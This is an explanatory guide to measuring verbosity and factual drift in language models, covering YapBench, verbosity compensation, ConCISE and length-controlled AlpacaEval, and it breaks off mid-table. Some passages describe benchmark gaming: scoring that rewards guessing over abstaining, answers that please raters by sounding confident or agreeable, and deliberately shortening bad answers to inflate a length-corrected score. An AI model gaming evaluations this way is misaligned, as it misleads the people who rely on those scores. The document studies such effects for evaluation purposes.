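# How to measure verbosity and factual drift in language models and trace them to training

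## What verbosity and factual drift are, and how a model is trained

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. One fault in their answers is verbosity, which is text beyond what the question needs. Another is factual drift, a decline in factual accuracy either over the course of one answer or between two versions of a model.

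Suppose someone asks when Albert Einstein was born. One answer gives the date, 14 March 1879, in a single sentence. Another runs to four paragraphs. It opens with the same date and his birthplace, Ulm, then covers his family's move to Munich and his later studies in Zurich. The third paragraph dates special relativity to 1905 and general relativity to 1915. The last states that Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for the theory of relativity and died in Princeton in 1955. All of this is true except the reason for the prize. The Nobel citation singles out his law of the photoelectric effect.

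Everything after the date is verbosity, including the parts that are true. If the user had asked for an account of Einstein's life, four paragraphs might have been about right. A long answer is verbose only if a shorter one would have sufficed, so someone must first decide what would have been enough.

The wrong reason for the prize is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Researchers count such errors by cutting an answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information and that a checker can verify separately. The long answer has ten: the date, Ulm, Munich, Zurich, the two theories with their years, the prize, the reason for it, and the place and year of death. Evidence supports nine of them, so the answer's factual precision, the share of its atomic claims that evidence supports, is 90%, against 100% for the single sentence. Factual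 recall measures how many of the facts a good answer should contain are present and supported. A question about a date of birth calls for one fact, which both answers include, but the single sentence would miss nearly everything if the question were about Einstein's life. A model can raise its precision by writing less, so precision without recall is a poor guide to whether an answer is useful.

The words "presented as fact" matter because they exclude errors that a model marks as uncertain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) likewise restricts "hallucination" to confident answers that are untrue, but many researchers do not. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.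 Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 wanted confident errors kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done this. A published hallucination rate may therefore include abstentions, in which a model declines to answer because it does not know. Abstentions reduce the number of questions a model gets right, but they don't mislead users.

### Two senses of factual drift

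"Factual drift" has no settled definition. *SIFT* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a model's misreading of the question. For example, a small model may read "10 dollars per kilo" as a total price and then calculate correctly from that misreading. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) uses it for statements about a video that the frames and subtitles do not support. Neither use involves a decline from one point to another. Related terms are just as loosely defined. "Language drift" means a statistical distance from human language in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), but in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) it means answering a Bangla exam question mostly in English.

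For someone diagnosing a model, two senses are useful, and they call for different tests.

Drift within an answer is a fall in accuracy from beginning to end. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, call it "semantic drift", a term they also use for loss of relevance and coherence. They had several models, including Meta's LLaMa2 and OpenAI's GPT-4, write short biographies, and found that correct facts tended to come first and incorrect ones later. ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found a similar decline when they asked 16 newer models for five facts in a single query. Accuracy was 51.3% on the fact requested first and 30.1% on the fifth. Those models are small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the size of the drop may not carry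 over to large commercial assistants. The Einstein answer fits the pattern, with its error in the last paragraph, but a single error could fall there by chance, so establishing drift requires a tendency across many answers.

Drift between versions is a fall in accuracy from an older model to its successor on the same questions. The best-known early case comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half the numbers were prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite, so it did about as well as it would have by always answering "composite". The average response also shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9. The paper calls this character count "verbosity", though the count doesn't show how much of the text is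 unnecessary. Accuracy fell here as answers became shorter, so drift and verbosity don't always increase together.

An average can hide losses too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study "negative flips", which are questions that the old version of a model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. These can occur even when the new version scores higher overall. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, correctly names the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor Qwen3 names the howler monkey. A single flip is not drift in the sense of a general fall in accuracy, but it may be all that matters to a user who relied on that answer.

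A model's name doesn't show which version is running. Providers update models without changing their names, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out, and an update meant for one task can alter behaviour on any other. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses "version drift" for changes in how a provider delivers the same model under the same name, and "product drift" for cases where the provider replaces or removes the model. The two may look identical to a user who sees only the answers.

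### Accuracy, faithfulness and self-agreement

A claim can only be judged false by checking it against something. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a user gives a model a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would mark this as an error because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions would accept it. Liu and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to specify a reference (a document, a database, the state of a game), how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An answer then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

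An answer can thus be accurate about the world but unfaithful to a supplied document, or the reverse. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text. Some researchers use separate terms for the two properties. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a distinction in which factuality is judged against an outside authority, and hallucination only against the evidence the model was supposed to use. Factual drift, in both of its senses, concerns accuracy about the world. Testing summaries of supplied documents measures faithfulness, so the results do not show whether the model's own factual knowledge has got worse.

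Agreement between a model's own answers is a separate property, and an evaluator can test it without a reference. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. At least two of these had to be wrong, and all three were, because his birthday is in autumn. Disagreement is therefore good evidence of error, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the answers are true. When ul Islam and colleagues asked the same questions singly and inside a longer query, the two answers were both right or both wrong in about three-quarters of cases, and for every model they were more often both wrong than both right.

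Repeated questioning can also help diagnose why a model got a question wrong. Kim and colleagues rephrase the question about ten times without adding hints. If the model answers any version correctly, it can retrieve the fact, and changing the prompt may help. If it is confidently wrong every time, it probably lacks the fact or can't retrieve it, and retraining or an outside source is more likely to help.

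### What each stage of training rewards

A model reads and writes tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. The answer ends when the software picks a special end token or reaches a preset limit, so its length isn't planned in advance. The model learns when to stop as it learns everything else, through training, which adjusts its parameters to make some continuations more probable. During training, developers save versions of the model called checkpoints. Researchers can later use these to investigate which stage introduced a fault.

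The stages usually come in the following order, though developers repeat and mix the later ones.

In pretraining, the model is trained on a very large body of text, one stretch at a time, to give high probability to the token that comes next. Training raises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. The model isn't answering questions at this stage, and nothing checks whether the text is true, so predicting a false sentence is rewarded the same way as predicting a true one. The result is called a base model.

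In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with example answers written by people or other models. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the model is now scored on how well it predicts each token of the example answer. It learns to imitate the examples, including their length and mistakes.

Preference tuning uses comparisons, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one a rater preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on these comparisons to predict which answer people prefer. The language model then writes new answers, and the reward model's scores for them serve as the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Both methods train the model to produce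 answers that raters prefer, whatever the reason for the preference. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that annotators often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that they favour answers that agree with them.

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem, typically in mathematics or programming. A program compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against tests, and the model earns a reward if the result is right. In its simplest form, this method gives no credit for brevity, for the truth of intermediate statements, or for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that some benchmarks likewise award one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". Under either scoring rule,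 guessing instead of abstaining can raise the score but never lower it.

### Reasoning text and the visible answer

Many recent models write reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, before the visible answer, which is the text meant for the user. Some open models enclose the reasoning in a marked block, and commercial assistants often hide it or show only a summary. A model may reason for thousands of tokens and then reply in one line, so anyone reporting a length has to specify whether it covers the reasoning or the visible answer.

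The GPT-4 case shows what goes wrong without the distinction. In 2023 the model wrote its working in the visible answer, so most of those 638 characters were the calculation. When Chen and colleagues asked the March version for only a yes or no, its accuracy was 59.6%, about 24 points lower than when it wrote out the working. The working evidently improved the model's accuracy, even though the reader needed only one word. A reasoning model can keep its working separate from the answer, which adds to the cost and the waiting time but doesn't give the reader more to read.

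Errors in the reasoning also need to be separated from errors in the answer. Liu and colleagues count only claims that the user can observe, so a false step that the model corrects before it answers is not a hallucination. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* judges the language of an answer from the text outside the reasoning block, and separately counts how often the fine-tuned models still produced a block. Sheng and Lu avoided the problem by switching off Qwen3's reasoning, which keeps reasoning text out of their comparison but doesn't show how the model behaves with reasoning on.

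### What excess length costs, and the order of work

Surplus text takes up readers' time. At 240 words a minute, the one-sentence answer about Einstein takes two seconds to read, and a 240-word answer takes a minute, much of it spent looking for the date. Whoever runs the model also pays more, because providers commonly charge by the token, often for reasoning text as well. A 300-token answer where 20 tokens would do costs fifteen times as much to generate. Energy use also rises roughly in proportion to the tokens generated, according to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark YapBench measures such excess. Extra claims also create more chances of error, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that precision itself falls as answers grow longer.

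Someone who suspects a model of verbosity or factual drift should first measure the length of its answers against an estimate of what each question needed. Quality scores are hard to interpret without knowing the answers' lengths, because the scores often come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. These judges can have a length bias, a preference for longer answers that their quality does not justify. Reward models can have the same bias.

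The investigator next measures accuracy, checking long answers claim by claim. They can then put the same questions to two versions of the model under the same settings and see whether verbosity or accuracy has changed. To find the cause, they repeat this comparison on the checkpoints before and after each stage of training. If the fault is absent before a stage and present after it, that stage is implicated, but further experiments have to establish which part of its data or reward was responsible. The last step is to correct the fault and repeat the measurements, because a model that makes half as many false claims may have done so by abstaining or by leaving out most of what it used to get right.

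## Measuring how much longer an answer is than it needs to be

Token count is the easiest measure of length to record, since providers report it with every answer and charge by it. But it is a poor measure of verbosity, partly because 300 tokens can be far too many for one question and too few for another. Answers that look identical to the user can also have different token counts.

One reason token counts can mislead is that models may use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it told developers that the new tokeniser could produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) put one long prompt through both tokenisers and got 7,335 tokens from the new one and 5,039 from the old, a ratio of 1.46. For a 30-page PDF, the ratio was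 1.08. Someone comparing the two versions by tokens could conclude that answers had grown by almost half when the wording was identical. Dividing by a fixed factor wouldn't correct this, because the ratio depends on the text.

Reasoning text also inflates the token count. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7 reasons more at higher effort settings and so produces more output tokens. Markdown formatting has a smaller effect, adding asterisks and hash signs that the reader sees only as headings, bold type and bullet points.

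An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by removing the reasoning and Markdown and counting the remaining characters, or by running one fixed tokeniser over every model's text. Either method measures only length, so measuring verbosity also requires an estimate of how long the answer needed to be.

### Baselines written by hand: YapBench

For YapBench (January 2026), Borisov and colleagues collected 304 English prompts for which a short answer is enough. For each prompt they wrote a baseline called the "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest text that would properly answer an ordinary user's question. They trimmed these baselines until any further cut would have made them wrong or unclear, and rewrote or dropped prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing.

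The prompts fall into three categories:

- Sixty are empty or ambiguous, such as a row of dots, "help" or "42". The baseline is a brief acknowledgement or a request for clarification, for example "Could you clarify your question?" (31 characters).
- Another 126 are factual questions with one stable answer. For "Who wrote 1984?" the baseline is "George Orwell" (13 characters).
- The remaining 118 ask for one line of code or a single command. To count the lines in a file, the baseline is `wc -l file.txt` (14 characters).

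For each prompt, the YapScore is the number of characters beyond the baseline:

YapScore = max(0, response length − baseline length)

If the baseline has 8 characters and the response has 248, the score is the difference, 240. Subtraction keeps the questions with the shortest answers from dominating an average, as they would with a ratio. The ratio here would be 31, but it would be 248 if the baseline had one character.

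The score for a category is the median over its prompts, and the YapIndex is the average of the three medians. If a model's medians are 60, 240 and 300, its index is 200. Each category counts equally, although there are twice as many factual questions as ambiguous prompts. A few very long answers barely change a median, so the index is stable, but a model can give overlong answers to four prompts in ten and still score well. Borisov and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the high percentiles too.

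A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the index. A program randomly draws the original number of prompts from each category, allowing repeats, and recalculates the index. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval, which the leaderboard shows as a ± figure. GPT-5.2 scored 86.8 ± 16.7 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 97.0 ± 28.9, so there is little reason to call either model terser. The interval covers only the choice of prompts, and different baselines or a second run of the same model could move the index further.

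Borisov and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, because they considered the factual and coding prompts trivial for any current assistant. As a result, a wrong one-word answer and an empty answer both score 0. They also did not record errors in the surplus text. Asked for the smallest planet, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast correctly answered Mercury, then added that Pluto has a larger diameter, even though it gave the diameters as 4,879 km for Mercury and 2,377 km for Pluto.

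### What YapBench found

The leaderboard has 76 entries for 62 models because 14 models appear both with and without reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, has the lowest index, at 22.7, and the highest index is 63 times as large. The table gives the median excess characters for a selection of entries.

| Model | Ambiguous input | Factual question | One-line code | YapIndex |
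|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 ± 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 ± 22.8 |
| Grok 4 | 129 | 248 | 2 | 126.3 ± 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 ± 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 ± 98.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 ± 487.2 |

The category scores are more useful for diagnosis than the index. GPT-5 and Grok 4 have fairly close overall scores, but GPT-5 adds almost nothing to factual answers and is wordy when the prompt is unclear, while Grok 4 pads factual answers and gives commands with almost no extra text. On ambiguous prompts, the extra length often comes from guessing what the user meant. Given only the number 42, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote about molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson before asking what the user had in mind.

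Newer models were slightly wordier. Across the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and index was 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation in the index. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong more than one time in ten. Some model families became much less wordy. The index for the Chinese developer Z.AI's models fell from 1,427 for GLM-4.5 to 931 for GLM-4.6 and 66 for GLM-4.7.

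Reasoning also had no consistent effect on the visible answer. In ten of the 14 pairs, switching it on changed the index by less than 16 characters. The index fell by 211 for DeepSeek-V3.2, by 196 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and by 108 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and it rose by 533 for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus. YapBench excludes reasoning text only where the provider reports it separately, so a jump as large as Qwen-Plus's could come from reasoning text counted as part of the answer. Reading some of the responses would help show whether the answers themselves got longer. These figures don't measure growth in reasoning text that is reported separately.

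A companion measure, YapTax, multiplies the surplus tokens by the provider's price. At the prices of 31 December 2025, GPT-4's surplus cost $1.39 per 1,000 prompts and Gemini 3 Pro's cost $1.20, even though GPT-4 had the third-lowest index and Gemini 3 Pro's was over four times as high. YapTax should use each model's own tokeniser, because the bill depends on it.

### Wordiness despite an instruction to be brief

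YapBench gives the models no instruction about length, so a high score may reflect only a default style. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, studied responses that could be shorter without losing information, even though the prompt asked for a concise answer. They call this verbosity compensation and compare it to the way people hesitate when they are unsure of an answer.

To detect this automatically, they used only questions with a reference answer of one to three tokens. They told 14 models to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could, and counted any response longer than three tokens as verbose. The questions came from five datasets covering research papers, collections of documents, books and film scripts, search results, and exam subjects.

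Every model was verbose on some questions in every dataset. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average rate, 13.62%, and GPT-4o averaged 29.39%. The paper's abstract gives 50.40% for GPT-4, but that figure matches GPT-4o's rate on books and film scripts alone. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the test still works on new models.

Zhang and colleagues also read verbose responses that were not fully correct and sorted them into five types: vagueness, repetition of the question, lists of several candidates, needless detail and needless formatting. When asked for the size of a dataset, which was 3,029, the model replied that it was very large. When asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, it answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit", where the reference answer was bunny costumes.

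Concise responses were usually more accurate. Accuracy was measured by recall, the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear in the response. Extra words can't lower this score, so if anything it favours verbose responses, but concise ones scored about 12 percentage points higher on average. The largest gap was 27.61 points, for Llama 3 70B on research papers. Verbose responses did better in seven of the 70 combinations of model and dataset, by as much as 9.43 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash on books and film scripts. Stronger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. The gap relative to each model's overall score correlated at between −0.34 and 0.09 with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes.

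Zhang and colleagues link the behaviour to uncertainty. For three open models they measured perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the tokens it produces. For one closed model they used a measure based on several sampled answers to the same question. In all four models, uncertainty rose with response length, with a sharp increase at around three tokens. They base their explanation on individual cases. When a model is uncertain, its probability is spread over many possible first tokens, and no informative one stands out. The response may then start with a safe opening, such as a repetition of the question, and it has to continue because such an opening rarely completes a sentence. The gap in accuracy doesn't show that the extra words do any harm, because a hard question can make a response both rambling and wrong.

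### Compressing the answer itself: ConCISE

Both of these tests depend on someone knowing the right answer, or at least its length. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, propose a score that needs no reference. A language model rewrites the answer in three ways: as a summary in new words, as a selection of its most relevant sentences, and as the original text with every inessential word removed. The score is the average length of the three versions as a share of the original:

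ConCISE = ⅓ × (summary length + extract length + pruned length) / answer length

If a 100-word answer shrinks to 40, 50 and 60 words, it scores 0.5. An answer that can't be shortened would score 1. (The paper describes the lengths in its formula as differences from the original, but then the score would rise with verbosity, which doesn't fit the positive correlation the paper reports with human ratings of conciseness.) Given a second prompt, a model checks whether each version keeps the meaning and all the names, dates and places, but the formula doesn't use the result.

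Ghafari and colleagues tested ConCISE on answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and on versions of those answers that GPT-4o had been told to pad. Its rank correlation with the ratings of three people ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, depending on which model did the compressing. When people chose the more concise of two answers, ConCISE matched their choice 90% to 94% of the time. GPT, when asked to choose directly, matched it only 39% of the time, which is below chance, as might be expected from an LLM judge with a length bias. The comparison did not include a plain word count, which might have done just as well on deliberately padded answers.

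ConCISE also fails to penalize material that is dense but irrelevant. The four-paragraph reply about Einstein's date of birth contains many places, theories and years, and a compressed version that kept them all would still be long. The reply could therefore score well even though the reader wanted only the date. Borisov and colleagues object that the method uses the original answer as its reference, when it should use what the question required.

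### Whether length can warn of a wrong answer

If verbose responses are less accurate, length might help identify answers that are likely to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sending each question to a weaker model first, then to a stronger one if the response exceeded three tokens. This achieved a higher F1 score than choosing between the two models at random for the same cost. But F1 falls when a response contains extra words, so some of the gain may reflect shorter responses rather than more accurate ones.

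In a more ordinary setting, response length barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and counted every response with the same tokeniser. When the models had only the question and its options, the median length was 280 tokens for correct responses and 256 for incorrect ones. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. Cliff's delta was 0.04, which means that a randomly chosen correct response would be longer than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 52% of the time.

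The models then answered again using a report that a separate system had compiled from a radiology reference site. Median response length grew to 660 tokens for correct responses and 668 for incorrect ones, with no detectable difference between the groups. Average accuracy rose from 74% to 81% as responses grew longer, but the models also had better evidence.

The pooled figures could hide a pattern within individual models. For example, if accurate models tend to write more, their long correct responses could mask a tendency for each model to write more when it is wrong. The two studies also gave different instructions. Zhang and colleagues asked for a phrase, so a longer response broke the instruction, while the radiology models could include explanations.

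Length is therefore worth trying as a warning sign of errors only when one model answers short questions under a strict instruction to be brief. Even then, an evaluator should first compare the error rates of the model's long and short responses on questions with known answers. Short responses can still be wrong or incomplete. In Zhang and colleagues' test, concise responses on research papers missed more than a third of the reference tokens on average.

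### Matching the measure to the prompt

YapScore works best for lookups, simple commands and unclear messages, where people can agree on a baseline. Its baselines for code are the most debatable, since a beginner who asks for a command may also want a sentence explaining what it does. Zhang and colleagues' test works for systems that must return only a value, such as a name for a database field, because any extra word is a fault. ConCISE works for answers of a paragraph or so without a written baseline. It is better at finding repetition and filler than irrelevant facts.

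None of these measures works on its own when the user wants a full explanation. A lesson on photosynthesis has no single shortest version, so its YapScore would depend mostly on who wrote the baseline, and with a terse baseline, useful examples would count as excess. A three-token limit would flag every explanation. For step-by-step reasoning, Zhang and colleagues tried a looser limit of ten tokens per step, but a short step can still be unnecessary. ConCISE may treat worked examples and warnings as removable, and Ghafari and colleagues acknowledge that teaching explanations and financial regulatory disclosures can look redundant but be essential.

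Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts that call for detail, so that the benchmark doesn't reward models for being too brief. Evaluators can build a small set of such prompts now. For each prompt, they list the points a good answer must contain, discard the answers that miss any of them, and compare the lengths of the rest. They should also report how many answers they discarded, since a model that often leaves out a necessary step could otherwise look concise.

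## Judging answer quality when the answers differ in length

For open-ended requests, such as advice or a piece of writing, nobody can list in advance everything a good answer must contain, so developers usually compare whole answers in pairs and count how often each model wins. Longer answers tend to win these comparisons, so a model can raise its score by writing more.

AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark of this kind, has 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot. The tested model and a fixed baseline model both answer every instruction. An LLM judge reads the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities:

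win rate = 100 × average of P(judge prefers the tested model's answer)

A model that does as well as the baseline scores 50%. In the results below, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one line in the prompt could change this score substantially. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be as concise as possible and keep all the necessary information lowered the rate to 22.9%. Asking for detail can also change how models rank. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 normally scored 15.7%, behind the open model Mixtral 8x7B at 18.3%, but it scored 24.4% when told to be detailed.

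### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They estimate this with a logistic regression, which adds up several influences and converts the total into a probability. Against a fixed baseline, the formula for prompt x is:

P(tested model wins) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γₓ)

The first term, θ, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second, d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly length is linked to winning. The tanh function flattens large differences, giving 0.76 for one standard deviation, 0.96 for two, and never more than 1. In the last term, γₓ is how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the tested model's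 chances.

The calculation runs as follows:

1. Fit a regression to the judge's verdicts on all the models on the leaderboard, with ψ fixed at 1, to estimate the difficulty γₓ of each prompt.
2. Keep those difficulties and estimate θ, φ and ψ separately for each model. Adding a new model then leaves the old scores unchanged.
3. Set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every prompt, and average the results.

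Suppose θ is 0.2, φ is 1, the prompt term is zero, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The total is 0.96, which gives a 72% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is 0.2 and the chance is 55%, so under this correction length accounts for 17 percentage points.

The table shows win rates under the three instructions, before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
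|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41.4 points to 9.7, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. The other models changed less. The June 2023 GPT-4's range fell from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5.4 to 6.2, although it shrank relative to the score. Asking for detail therefore still helped most of these models after the correction. Either the detailed answers were really better or the regression removed too little of the effect of length.

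The correction also moved the June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, up 20 places on the leaderboard. Across 38 models, the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is some evidence that the corrected scores are closer to human preferences, but the improvement has a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance.

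A developer could exploit the correction by shortening bad answers, because the regression then attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, cutting its answers to a few characters unless they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ only lowered the latter to 12.2%.

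### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They treat the quality a judge perceives as the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts an answer for reasons unrelated to length, such as correctness, consistency and an inoffensive tone. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy, roughly how much varied content the answer adds to the prompt.

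To separate the two, they changed one while trying to hold the other steady. Pasting an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did badly against ordinary answers with similar information mass. When the instructions changed only the amount of information, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Ten reward models ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order.

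Making answers longer eventually stopped helping, even when the added text was relevant. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for answers in five length ranges and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. Answers averaging 146 words won 20.7% of comparisons and those averaging 708 words won 71.2%, but those averaging 913 words won 67.0%.

These experiments show that GPT-4 Turbo does not reward every kind of length, but not that the information it rewards is useful. Conditional entropy doesn't measure truth or relevance to the user's question, so a false reason for Einstein's Nobel Prize can add as much information mass as the true one. Simply adding the two parts is also an assumption, since the experiments show only that each part affects the win rate.

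Hu and colleagues' alternative to the regression, AdapAlpaca, matches answers by length before the judge compares them. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a reference answer to each prompt in each of five length bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000. The judge compares a 150-word answer with the 0–200-word reference, and a 500-word answer with the 400–600-word reference.

They then asked 25 technology workers who know language models well to compare the same answers. The last row of the table comes from prompting GPT-4 Turbo for rich detail, relevance and logical order.

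| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | People, ordinary baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

### Whether the correction removes credit for useful content

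Hu and colleagues take these results as evidence against the length-controlled win rate. People chose the concise answers only 10.8% of the time, but the length-controlled win rate was 35.2%. In the last row, people clearly preferred the new answers, but the length correction removed the whole gain.

This comparison is partly unfair, because the controlled score estimates the result at equal lengths, while people were comparing answers of unequal length. Human votes on length-matched answers are a better test. The controlled score differs from those votes by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, compared with 24.4, 7.5 and 17.3 in the first comparison. The judge's own verdicts on matched answers are within about a point of the human ones. So the regression does seem to remove too much credit from the last set of answers, but less than the first comparison suggests. The matched references are also new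 texts, and GPT-4 Turbo may write better at some lengths than at others, so neither method isolates length perfectly.

The regression uses lengths and verdicts but no information about content. If one model's medical answers are longer because they include a necessary warning, and the judge prefers them for that warning, the regression can still attribute the win to length. The same adjustment would be right if the extra text were padding.

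Matching lengths can also hide verbosity. A four-paragraph reply about Einstein's date of birth would be compared with a four-paragraph reference, and it could win even though one sentence was enough. Hu and colleagues give a similar case, in which the question was whether a tweet was offensive. People preferred a concise reference to an answer of several hundred words, while GPT-4 preferred the long answer. When the reference was about as long as the answer, people and GPT-4 agreed. Matching the lengths made the comparison fairer, but it no longer showed that people found the answer too long.

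Evaluators should report the raw win rate, a length-controlled or length-matched win rate, and the average answer lengths together. If a new version of a model improves only on the raw win rate, the gain probably depends on longer answers. Someone then has to read a sample of those answers and decide whether the added text was needed.

### Why one correction doesn't suit every judge

All the figures so far come from a single judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five judges in tests run between April and June 2025. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and an expanded version that was meant to elaborate without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie, so Soumik measured bias as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. A score of +1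 means the judge always chose the longer answer.

Soumik also took 25 thorough answers and cut each to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. A judge that always chose the shorter answer would fail this test.

The judges used several prompts. With the minimal prompt, they gave a verdict and a reason. With the step-by-step prompt, they wrote an analysis before the verdict. The combined prompt added scores on five criteria, and the judges compared the answers twice, in opposite orders. If the two verdicts differed, the result counted as a tie.

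| Judge | Expansion bias, minimal prompt | Expansion bias, step-by-step | Expansion bias, combined | Chose the complete answer, minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
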